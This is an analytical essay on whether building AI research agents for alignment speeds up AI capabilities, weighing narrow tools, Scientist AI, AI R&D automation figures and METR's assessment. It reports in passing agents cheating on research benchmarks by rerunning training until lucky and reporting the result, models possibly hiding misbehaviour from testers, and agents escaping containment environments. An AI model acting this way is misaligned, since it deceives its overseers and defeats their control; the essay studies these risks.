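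These tools depend entirely on general models and are narrow only in agency. But if an alignment group uses an existing model, building the tool itself adds almost nothing to capabilities. *Cyborgism* treats the downstream risk as more serious. Capabilities researchers could adopt the same methods, which the essay identifies as the weakest point of its plan. It suggests avoiding public demonstrations and tools that work straight out of the box, but expects these barriers to work less well as the tools become more useful. Alignment researchers may also be tempted to automate the steering themselves. The program can record each choice a skilled user makes when pruning branches, and enough of these choices would be good training data for a model that does its own steering.

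### Proof checkers and interpretability tools

A theorem prover works on statements in a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof without AI. Finding the proof is harder, and general models have become useful for it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which helped reach a silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, combines a pre-trained language model with the learning method behind AlphaZero, the company's program for chess and Go.

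Alignment researchers could use provers on mathematical theories of agents and on the software surrounding a model. For example, an engineer might use formal verification to prove that a program meant to confine an AI logs every message it passes on. But someone must first write down the property to prove, and nobody knows how to write "does not deceive its users" as a statement about billions of numerical weights. People would therefore still have to do the hardest conceptual work.

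Proof checking also helps capabilities research, because a checker that can mark any number of proofs right or wrong provides an ideal reward for training a model to reason. AlphaProof learned this way. The ordinary checkers mathematicians use add nothing new, since capabilities researchers have them too. But a much better proof finder would be a more capable reasoning system, even if it were built for alignment.

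Interpretability tools vary just as widely. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe the activity inside a larger network as a combination of recurring patterns. It can do nothing else, so it is narrow in training, ability and agency. But the patterns come without labels, and there may be far too many for people to examine.

In 2023, OpenAI automated the labelling of individual neurons, as described in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues). GPT-4 read passages of text along with a record of how strongly a neuron in the much older GPT-2 had responded to them, and wrote an explanation such as "references to films". It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's responses to other text, and the explanation's score measured how well those predictions matched the actual responses. OpenAI did this for all 307,200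 neurons. Most explanations scored poorly, but more than 1,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8. Scores also rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, so although the task is narrow, the tool improves with the general model behind it. OpenAI had not built GPT-4 for this purpose, so the tool itself added little to capabilities, but an alignment team that wanted better labels would still have reason to welcome a stronger model.

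### A predictor without goals

Bengio and colleagues propose a more ambitious tool called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain the available evidence, and another would combine those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The system would have no goals and would only answer questions. They suggest using it to help human scientists, to act as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other AI systems, and to help people build superintelligence more safely. For alignment research, it might be useful for judging results. If it could give well-calibrated estimates of how likely a new model is to cause harm, it would provide the kind of assessment that Bowkis and colleagues expect people and agents to get wrong.

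Scientist AI would not be narrow in ability. It is supposed to answer any question and propose experiments in any science, presumably including machine learning. Using it as a guardrail makes limiting its ability even less practical, because Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail must be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards. In the short term, they plan to make one by further training an existing frontier model, which already has general ability. Their long-term plan is to train a new system from scratch, which would require developing that ability themselves.

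Removing goals also takes more than leaving out the part that acts. Developers of today's assistants first train them to imitate text by people, who have goals, and then reward them for answers that users approve of. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a training process meant to avoid both influences. It would rewrite most of the data as reports that somebody made a claim, so that the predictor has to explain why people say things and doesn't learn to say them itself. It would also never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. Under stated assumptions, they prove that at any point in training

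P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors found at any one level of training error before training has favoured some over others, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the risk would be at most 1 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to cause a catastrophe, and that *C* is modest because nothing in the training rewards such coordination. A proof checker could confirm that the inequality follows from the assumptions, but not that a real training run satisfies them.

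The argument also covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, not misuse or the safety of agents that people build around it. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe how easily a user could build such an agent, by repeatedly asking the predictor what an agent with a certain goal would do next and having another program do it. They suggest using a second copy of Scientist AI to refuse dangerous requests, but this would work only while the people running the system kept that copy in place.

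Nobody yet knows how useful the predictor would be. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the program that would rewrite the data but doesn't supply the program. Bengio launched LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate "core components" of Scientist AI. Canada and Germany followed in September with up to 300 million Canadian dollars, when LawZero (2026) still described the system as under development. If the system succeeds, AI will have gained a general capacity for scientific reasoning, which is a capabilities advance even if in a much safer form.

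### Training for conceptual reasoning

Some researchers accept that alignment needs a capable model and want to choose which capabilities arrive first. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt and Stastny propose making AI able to do safety work in place of people earlier, relative to when it becomes more dangerous. Handing the work to a less capable model should be safer, so they want that model to be unusually good at messy conceptual questions for its general level. They acknowledge that some general acceleration may be unavoidable. A project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, aims to measure and improve how language models reason about questions with no available right answer, such as those in philosophy. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai hopes that an AI with better strategic judgement might realize that rapid self-improvement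 was too dangerous and help people arrange a pause, but he warns that an unaligned AI could use the same judgement to take over.

These models would help most with the parts of alignment research that current agents do worst. They would also be general language models with an unusual mix of strengths, which may not last. AI systems are poor at both alignment and capabilities research partly because they reason badly without feedback on whether they are right, so an improvement there would help with both. Methods also spread from one kind of problem to another. For example, asking a model to think step by step improved its answers on many kinds of problem, and the technique became part of the background to today's reasoning models.

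Supporters sometimes answer that a small safety project is unlikely to advance frontier capabilities when companies are already spending billions on them. That argument is weaker if, as they also say, conceptual reasoning is neglected and easy to improve. If improving it would also help capabilities research, companies have missed a valuable improvement, and the project may show them how to make it.

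### The lack of ground truth

If Anyone Builds It's *Why would making humans smarter help?* raises a more basic difficulty, which is that no one has a collection of correct solutions to the alignment problem. Developers can train a model to play chess because they know who won, and to write code because they can run the code. For alignment, they have nothing to train a specific ability on and no way to tell whether a model's proposed solution is safe.

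The objection is too strong if it is meant to cover every part of alignment. Chen and colleagues had benchmarks for ten alignment failures, and their agents made progress on all ten. A narrow tool could presumably learn to do some of the same work from the same scores. But the objection was about solving alignment, and no such benchmark exists for that.

A developer might train the model indirectly, by having it judge arguments in fields where the correct answers become known later. For example, it could learn to predict which published psychology findings will replicate, then apply the same skill to claims about alignment. But a skill general enough to carry over from psychology experiments to alignment would probably carry over to machine learning experiments too. Training on problems closely related to alignment would keep the ability narrow, but those problems lack good answers.

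Scientist AI would approach the gap differently, by training a predictor to treat "this claim is true" as a hidden variable that helps explain why people made the claim. The predictor would thus learn to assign probabilities even to claims that no one had settled. Bengio and colleagues recognize that this might not work in fields with few direct observations, and they treat its success there as an assumption that experiments must test. Aligning systems more capable than people is an extreme case, because no such systems exist to observe.

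The lack of ground truth weakens the narrow-tools reply more than it weakens the case for AI assistance in general. A developer who can't train for alignment directly will train on mathematics, code and other problems with clear answers, and hope that good judgement about alignment comes with greater general ability. This means building more general systems, which the reply was supposed to avoid.

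### Why tools tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2016) argues that a useful tool built without agency won't stay that way, because its users will want agents. Gwern gives two reasons why they will.

Economic pressure to remove people from the process grows as a tool improves, because a person who stays limits how much a better tool can speed up the work. The same arithmetic led Leike to aim for 99% automation. Gwern's example is chess played by teams of people and computers. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting the mistakes of the opposing team's human player, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

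The other reason is that being able to act makes a system better at learning. For example, a learner might have to find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes". It needs roughly a thousand random labelled examples to locate the point to within a thousandth, but only ten if it can choose them, because asking about the middle of the remaining interval halves it each time and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern finds the same advantage at every level, from deciding which part of an image to examine to deciding what experiment to run. He also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools, since an agent can do whatever a tool does by refraining from acting. The proof applies to performance, given enough training, but not to safety, because a misaligned agent might not refrain when it should.

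*Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a tool for the best plan within the resources available, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let the AI do the work. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents even when nobody intends it. It also argues that the companies do intend it, because their customers want agents.

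Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued instead that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency. Events since then have supported Gwern's view, at least in software. The agents that Wen and colleagues used for alignment also did better when they could choose their own steps than when they followed a fixed sequence.

A better defence of tools is that an alignment group could choose to accept a slower one. Gwern describes what competition selects, but such a group isn't trading shares against faster rivals. The choice is harder to justify if the group is racing against capabilities research, although it remains possible. Most of the intelligence may also be in tools, even in a world full of agents. Large models get much of their knowledge from learning to predict fixed collections of text, so the part that turns a predictor into an agent can be comparatively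 small. This is encouraging for safety, because an agent with an honest predictor at its core would be easier to oversee. But if so, whoever builds a powerful predictor has also done most of the work of building a powerful agent, which makes the capabilities advance harder to avoid.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a useful test of whether limiting a system's tasks limits its effects. It works only on problems where a computer can score proposed solutions. The user provides a starting program and a scoring function. Google's general-purpose Gemini models suggest changes to the program, the scoring function runs each new version, and the system keeps the promising ones to build on in the next round. It doesn't choose its own problems or decide what counts as success, so it is quite limited compared with a research agent.

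AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method mathematicians had derived from Volker Strassen's work in 1969. Google also applied AlphaEvolve to its own computing. According to Google DeepMind, a scheduling rule that the system discovered recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The system also made one component of Gemini's training software 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It sped up another common component of language models by up to 32.5% and suggested a way to simplify a circuit in Google's AI chips.

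A component that runs 23% faster takes 1/1.23, or about 81%, of the time it took before. Since that 19% saving cut total training time by only 1%, the component must have taken up about a twentieth of the total. Google DeepMind called such gains moderate and said that the cycle of improvement took months. Still, a 1% saving on a very large training run is worth a lot of money, and this one directly helped make the company's general model, which AlphaEvolve also uses.

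This was because some of the tasks in the range were steps in building AI. The size of the range had little to do with it. Many problems in capabilities research have a clear score, such as the speed of a program or the error of a model, so a tool limited to well-scored problems can still do much of what capabilities researchers want. An alignment team could use such a system to search for better ways to detect deception, if it had a score it trusted. But anyone could swap in a different score and use the system for capabilities research, as with the software that Anthropic released.

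A proof checker or a sparse autoencoder is different because its output doesn't feed into training in the same way. Most specialized systems in distant fields are also different, including the biology models that might help with human enhancement. A sensible test of a proposed tool would therefore measure how much of the work of building AI it could do, as well as how many kinds of task it can handle.

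### Usefulness against narrowness

The narrower a tool is, the less of the research it can speed up. If a tool makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

The shares and speeds below are invented, but they show how the trade-off works.

| Help available | Share of the work | Speed-up on that share | Overall speed-up |
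|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized tools for proofs and interpretability | 20% | 100 times | 1.25 times |
| Language models under human direction | 60% | 1.5 times | 1.25 times |
| Both, on separate parts of the work | 80% | as above | 1.66 times |
| General research agent | 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |

A tool that does a fifth of the work a hundred times faster than people helps no more than one that slightly speeds up most of the work. Making the specialized tool even faster would hardly matter, because the other four-fifths would still take as long as before. This calculation undervalues some tools, since it assumes that people would otherwise have done the work themselves. No team would have labelled 307,200 neurons by hand, so automating the labelling made a new kind of study possible. That could be worth more than saving time on existing work, if the labels are good enough to use.

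Aguirre suggests that people could combine limited tools into sophisticated systems while still overseeing the whole. This would cover more of the work, but a person or an AI would still have to decide which tool to use, notice when a result looks wrong and choose what to try next. If a person does this, their time limits how much gets done, while an AI would need the planning ability that distinguishes a research agent from its tools.

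The argument that narrow tools would be enough is therefore most convincing for tasks with a precise question and an answer that people can check, where the tool needs no new general model and does little to help build one. Examples are checking proofs, verifying the software that confines an AI and finding patterns in a network's activity. The argument is least convincing for deciding what to study and judging whether a system is safe, which seem to need broad ability. Language models can help with more of this work when people lead the research, and using them this way adds almost nothing to capabilities in itself, but only because others have already built the general models. A defender who relies on this approach is no longer claiming that general models are unnecessary, but that they will exist anyway.

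## How building and using research agents advances AI capabilities

Building a general research agent could advance AI capabilities, as premise (2) claims, in four ways. The finished agent may itself be more capable than earlier AI systems. Its owner can use it to help develop the next model. Developers can reuse the tasks it trained on, the programs that graded its attempts, and the methods behind both. Finally, its sales and its example can attract money and competitors.

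Strictly, the agent's own ability is the only capabilities advance built into making it. The other effects are downstream, since they happen only if someone takes further action. Reuse of methods is a borderline case because the engineers would still know the methods even if they never used or released the agent. Most published measurements concern agents that help develop their successors, so they are evidence about a downstream effect.

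### The agent itself

How much an agent adds to capabilities depends on whether its builders use an existing model or train a new one. Chen and colleagues built their agents from an existing Claude model, which made it more useful for alignment but added little to what AI systems could already do. A group that trains a new model because existing ones aren't good enough advances capabilities in the process. The further its model surpasses everyone else's at research, the larger that advance is.

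Much of that skill would be useful outside alignment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives an AI system the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to rerun everything and confirm the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic also tests how much Claude can speed up a piece of model-training code. Claude's best result went from 3 times to 52 times the original speed in under a year, according to Gaugr, a website that summarizes Anthropic's data. Speeding up one program is weak evidence of faster research, but a capabilities researcher would want the same skill.

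Benchmarks may exaggerate how good agents are at real research. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 working systems to see what a reviewer could check. Of these systems, 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% of the papers reported any check that the results were new. Nine systems ran the whole cycle of proposing and testing ideas on their own. Seven of them tested ideas only through mechanical reruns, and another had only self-reported support. Only one had been validated by an external check, and it was older than any agent built on a language model. The survey covers public systems, so we can learn little from it about large companies' private ones. It also doesn't show that the results are wrong. But if an agent's papers are often unsound, building it advances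 capabilities less than its makers claim, and it is less useful for alignment too.

Through this channel, premise (2) is almost certainly true for a group that trains an agent more capable than the best existing ones, and close to false for a group that builds an agent from a model it can already buy.

### How much of AI research AI already does

Once a capable agent exists, its owner can use it to build a better one. The most detailed public measure of this is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) Claude performs. It uses a scale developed by the research institute Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while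 a person supervises.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work had reached at least the level of collaboration. Anthropic found no area in which Claude had reached AL5, which would require it to identify a problem and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without people. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

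Anthropic built the index from its own records, including Slack messages, and no other company has published figures that use the same method. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate work that AI produced.

The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast the research goes. Claude might lead a task that a person would have finished just as quickly, or one that nobody would otherwise have done. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now writes 80% of the company's code. That figure doesn't measure research speed either, because a team can write far more code without learning more from it.

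OpenAI's claim in September 2026 to have an "automated research intern" is harder to assess, because it concerns tasks the system does under human direction and includes no estimate of how much faster the company's research has become. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI is working towards an automated researcher meant to advance both deep learning and alignment.

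### Why a tenfold speed-up may only double the pace

Suppose that improving a model takes 100 days of work. Agents take over 60% of it and do their part ten times faster, while people do the remaining 40% at the old speed. The project now takes 40 + 6 = 46 days, so the whole runs

1 / (0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.2 times

as fast. If the agents finished their part instantly, the other 40 days would remain and the speed-up would be 2.5. Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law.

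Anthropic says it has run into this limit. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the constraint as Claude generates more code. Suppose checking took 10 of the 40 remaining days, and the agents' output takes twice as long to check. The project then takes 56 days, and the speed-up falls from 2.2 to 1.8. A company could avoid this by having agents do the checking, but it would then have to trust them more or accept more errors.

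The same arithmetic applies to one of Anthropic's scenarios, reported by The Decoder, in which firms of 100 people do the work of 10,000. For this to happen, people could do at most 1% of the work behind each result.

### Whether AI has doubled the pace of progress

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to something like extra computing power.

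In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had not reached this point. The company said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the real figure was above two.

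METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant to give early warning.

METR also made its own measurement, spending eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen people. It used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, to compare how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has since risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on evidence it could not publish, METR judged overall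 that models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

The estimates vary with what people count:

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Speed relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report of August 2026 | Anthropic's research, effect of AI | Less than 2 times |
| Anthropic's document on Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic's models, without the newest unreleased ones | 1.7 times |
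| METR's main analysis | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times |
| METR's alternative analyses | The same question with different methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's comparison across companies | Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic staff, in informal polls | Their own work | About 12 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across companies. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would make its later growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also said it might be overestimating the acceleration, because the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR could also be underestimating the acceleration, for instance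 if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

The staff's own estimates are the least reliable. METR treated them as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. In May 2026, METR had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its vague questions.

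Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR was confident that training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not begun to grow faster. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. If the contributions add up and AI caused 80% of a doubling in the rate of progress, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. If the rate rose to only 1.3 times the old one, which was METR's low figure, AI would have added about a quarter of the old rate.

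Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment and had more access than any previous outsider, so its judgement deserves some weight. But the public evidence alone supports the claim that there was a speed-up much better than it supports any particular estimate of its size.

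Other companies' data give a less dramatic picture of what agents can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI at work. The length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success, measured by the time a person would need, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasters had predicted from METR's benchmark results. Naam argues that benchmarks leave out much of the mess of ordinary work because they need answers a computer can mark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models and reached a different view of the trend in a November METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, though they say these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

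Naam and METR may both be right. Naam compares agents with forecasts of rapid progress, and agents could be falling behind those forecasts even if they have sped up research a great deal. An agent that fails at long, messy projects can still save a researcher days of work on short ones. Naam also uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable detail.

### How much faster the researchers must be

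Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates how much more research labour it would take to double the overall pace of progress. She measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency both double, effective compute quadruples.

Suppose algorithms and training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, measured on a logarithmic scale. Doubling total progress means going from two units a year to four. If training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast as before. If algorithms had originally contributed twice as much as compute, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's range is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because both the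 speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms also takes compute for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Doubling the pace without extra experiment compute therefore takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which happens sooner at a faster pace. Cotra allows for this and estimates roughly a tenfold increase in labour, with a wide margin on either side. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement is only modest support for the estimate because METR had a low opinion of those polls.

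Cotra's model and the 46-day example imply different limits on the speed-up. In the example, better agents can't raise it above 2.5 times, because people still have to do their 40% of the work. In Cotra's model, a hundredfold increase in labour would still make discovery ten times as fast. The model assumes that more thinking can always partly make up for a shortage of experiments. How dangerous this channel could become depends heavily on whether that assumption is true.

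### Whether the gains feed on themselves

If agents help build better agents, each improvement could lead to the next. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The loop speeds up on its own only if each improvement leads, through these stages, to another at least as large.

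Whether the gains from AI research labour grow or shrink over time depends partly on how much labour each model improvement adds. Hypothetically, suppose a 10% improvement in models adds 30% more labour. If experiments matter as much as labour and there is no extra compute for them, total effort rises by about 14% (the square root of 1.3 is about 1.14). If half of that turns into better models, the next improvement is 7%, and the gains shrink each round. If the first improvement had added 50% more labour instead, effort would have risen by about 22% and the next improvement would have been 11%, so the gains would grow.

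Davidson thinks METR's findings show that better models supply more labour than he had believed. He also thinks they refute the strongest versions of the view that a shortage of compute will hold research back, since progress has roughly doubled without hitting that limit. But compute could become the constraint later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, and researchers could not find or use those without larger training runs. He now expects AI to automate its own research sooner, but still thinks a runaway increase in capabilities is far from inevitable. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next twelve months, though its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

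Zvi is more alarmed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) He says people outside the companies had expected much less, and cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Forecasters who underestimated this year's speed-up may have also underestimated what comes next, but one surprising year does not show that the gains will compound.

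There is now good evidence that one company's research agents advance capabilities when used for capabilities work, and suggestive evidence that other companies' agents do too, though nobody outside the companies knows the size of the effect with any precision. An alignment team that builds an agent doesn't cause this effect until somebody assigns the agent to capabilities work. In a company that does both alignment and capabilities work, that may only require giving another team access.

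### Methods that serve both purposes

To train a research agent, a group also has to build practice problems, graders to score the agent's attempts and ways to detect cheating. Some of this work is specific to alignment. A sycophancy benchmark, for example, is of little use for improving a model's mathematics. The method for turning benchmark scores into better agents is much easier to reuse. In the software from Chen and colleagues, for instance, a user can replace the safety benchmarks with others.

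Alignment methods can also make a research agent work. In *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress*, Kim gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback and expects something similar with automated researchers. Research is hard to judge, and an agent trained on a judge's scores will find ways to score well without doing good research. A developer has to solve this problem before the agent is worth using for either safety or capabilities research.

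The agents that cheated in Anthropic's studies, for example by rerunning the same training until they got lucky, behaved as Kim would predict. A capabilities team would have the same problem, because an agent that reports a lucky run as a discovery wastes the team's time and compute. The remedies would therefore help both alignment and capabilities teams. One remedy is to combine several benchmarks so that an agent can't succeed by exploiting one, and this works just as well when the benchmarks test reasoning.

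Misalignment may therefore be slowing capabilities research. Kim expects people to catch the first deceptive automated researchers fairly easily and dismiss them as useless. He would consider it good if nobody could fix the problem for a long time, because people would have longer to prepare for more capable AI. An alignment group that makes agents honest enough to do alignment research may also remove one of the obstacles that stops others from using them to build stronger AI.

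According to Ding and colleagues' survey, the most trustworthy discoveries by language-model systems have come where a program could verify the results, as with formal proofs or AlphaEvolve's scored tasks. A reliable way to judge less clear-cut research could extend this success to much of science, including machine learning.

Kim suggests working on alignment benchmarks that stay reliable even when an agent tries hard to exploit them. Future automated researchers could use them, while today's developers would gain less. He concedes that such benchmarks might also speed up practical alignment now, and that building good ones may require capable, trustworthy AI. Methods too inefficient for current products might be another option, if experiments with them still taught researchers something about future systems.

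Secrecy can reduce the reuse of methods, and Anthropic seems to think this is worth doing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, responded to METR's assessment by defending the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". A company has an obvious interest in keeping its methods from competitors, but the second reason would apply to a nonprofit too. However, secrecy also hinders safety work, because other researchers can't check methods they can't see or use them to align their own models.

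No one has measured how much capabilities research gains from methods made for alignment, so the support for this part of premise (2) is argument and a few examples. The claim is most convincing for general methods of grading research and catching cheating, and least convincing for tests of a particular failure.

### Money and competitors

A useful agent can also advance capabilities by making money. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. The companies spend this money on compute, which helps them train better models and sell more.

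Most of this revenue comes from general products, including Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rather than from agents built for alignment. According to The Next Web, Claude Code makes 4.5% of all public code changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. A company that develops an agent for its safety team and then sells it adds to this revenue, but a nonprofit that uses its agent only for its own research does not.

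Money paid for continued growth in training compute, but METR found that faster growth in compute was not the reason Anthropic's models began to improve faster. This also limits how much of the speedup money can explain. Money matters more for maintaining the earlier rate of improvement, because it pays for the training compute that, in Cotra's calculation, still contributes its usual share of progress each year.

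A successful agent might also encourage competitors to build their own, even if its makers kept it private and only announced what it could do. This effect was probably larger when people still doubted that AI could do research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites statements by the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind that they expected automated AI researchers within a few years. Such companies would learn little from one more demonstration by an alignment group, because they already believe such agents are possible.

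The argument from money and competition for premise (2) is therefore strong for a company that sells its agents, but weak for a group that doesn't sell them and reveals little. Unlike the built-in effect, the effect through money and competition depends almost entirely on how the makers run their organization.

### Whether safety research speeds up as much

An agent that speeds up capabilities research could speed up safety research too. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research will gain less because safety is harder to measure. A model that stops misbehaving in tests may have become safer, or it may have learned to hide its misbehaviour from testers. An agent needs a score or verdict to improve, so it will tend to make faster progress where these are reliable.

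Research agents could speed up capabilities research more than safety research if they can automate more of it. Suppose agents can do 60% of capabilities research but only 30% of safety research, in both cases ten times faster than people. Capabilities research then runs 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2 times, as fast, and safety research runs 1/(0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.4 times, as fast. Safety research falls further behind, which is the opposite of differential progress.

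Chan and colleagues also worry that governments, which need time to understand a technology and write rules for it, may not keep up with faster AI research. On the other hand, agents could make AI research easier to oversee. They produce extensive records of what they do, companies can monitor them more continuously than people would accept, and researchers who no longer write code could spend that time on oversight. Chan and colleagues admit, though, that researchers might spend it on advancing capabilities instead.

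They therefore recommend that companies track safety and capabilities research separately. A company could give agents matched tests of both, survey both kinds of team about how much AI helps them, or run trials in which some staff work with AI and others without. They found little data of this kind and could not tell whether AI was raising the productivity of safety teams more or less than that of other teams.

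Anthropic has since published estimates of how much compute it spends on safety. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute, according to Mint, and about 12% of its compute for AI-driven R&D. A unit of compute spent on safety was thus roughly twice as likely to go to AI-driven work as a unit spent on other R&D. This is some evidence that agents can help with safety, but it covers a single week, and compute is a poor measure of research that relies on human expertise. Anthropic calls the estimates conservative, but they still imply that almost nine-tenths of the compute for AI-driven R&D went to other purposes.

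Read strictly, premise (2) is about building an agent, and it is true of any group that has to train a better agent than any that exists. The far larger effects that METR and Cotra describe come from using thousands of agents to develop new models. An alignment group can avoid causing these effects if it controls who uses its agent. That is much easier for an independent group than for a safety team inside a company trying to build the next model.

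## Whether such agents will be built anyway

A research agent that advances AI capabilities does little extra harm if another developer would have finished the same agent a week later. The built-anyway reply denies premise (3) of the objection, that the advance would not have happened anyway. Leike gave an early version of this reply in a short passage of the 2022 essay that proposed his minimal viable product for alignment.

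### Leike's answer and Ladish's rejoinder

Leike said one of the main downsides of his plan was that a system much like his might speed up AI progress more than alignment. People doing empirical alignment research spend most of their time on the same tasks as other machine learning researchers, so by the time AI could contribute much to alignment, it might already be automating machine learning research in general. Leike thought this automation was very likely to happen anyway, and that the models' limited capabilities were the main obstacle. If so, he concluded, work on his system "wouldn't impact the overall rate of AI progress".

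This conclusion depends on what the alignment team does. If a lack of capability is holding automation back, a team that makes other people's models trustworthy doesn't change that, but a team that trains a more capable model because existing ones aren't good enough at research helps to fix it. Leike's argument therefore applies to the plan he later described to Filan, which leaves the ordinary machine learning work to the rest of the field, but not to an alignment group that trains a stronger general model of its own.

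The obstacle may also have changed since 2022. OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026 because its agents had escaped the environments meant to contain them. If companies now hold back partly because they can't trust their agents, work that makes agents trustworthy could speed up capabilities research too, as Kim argued.

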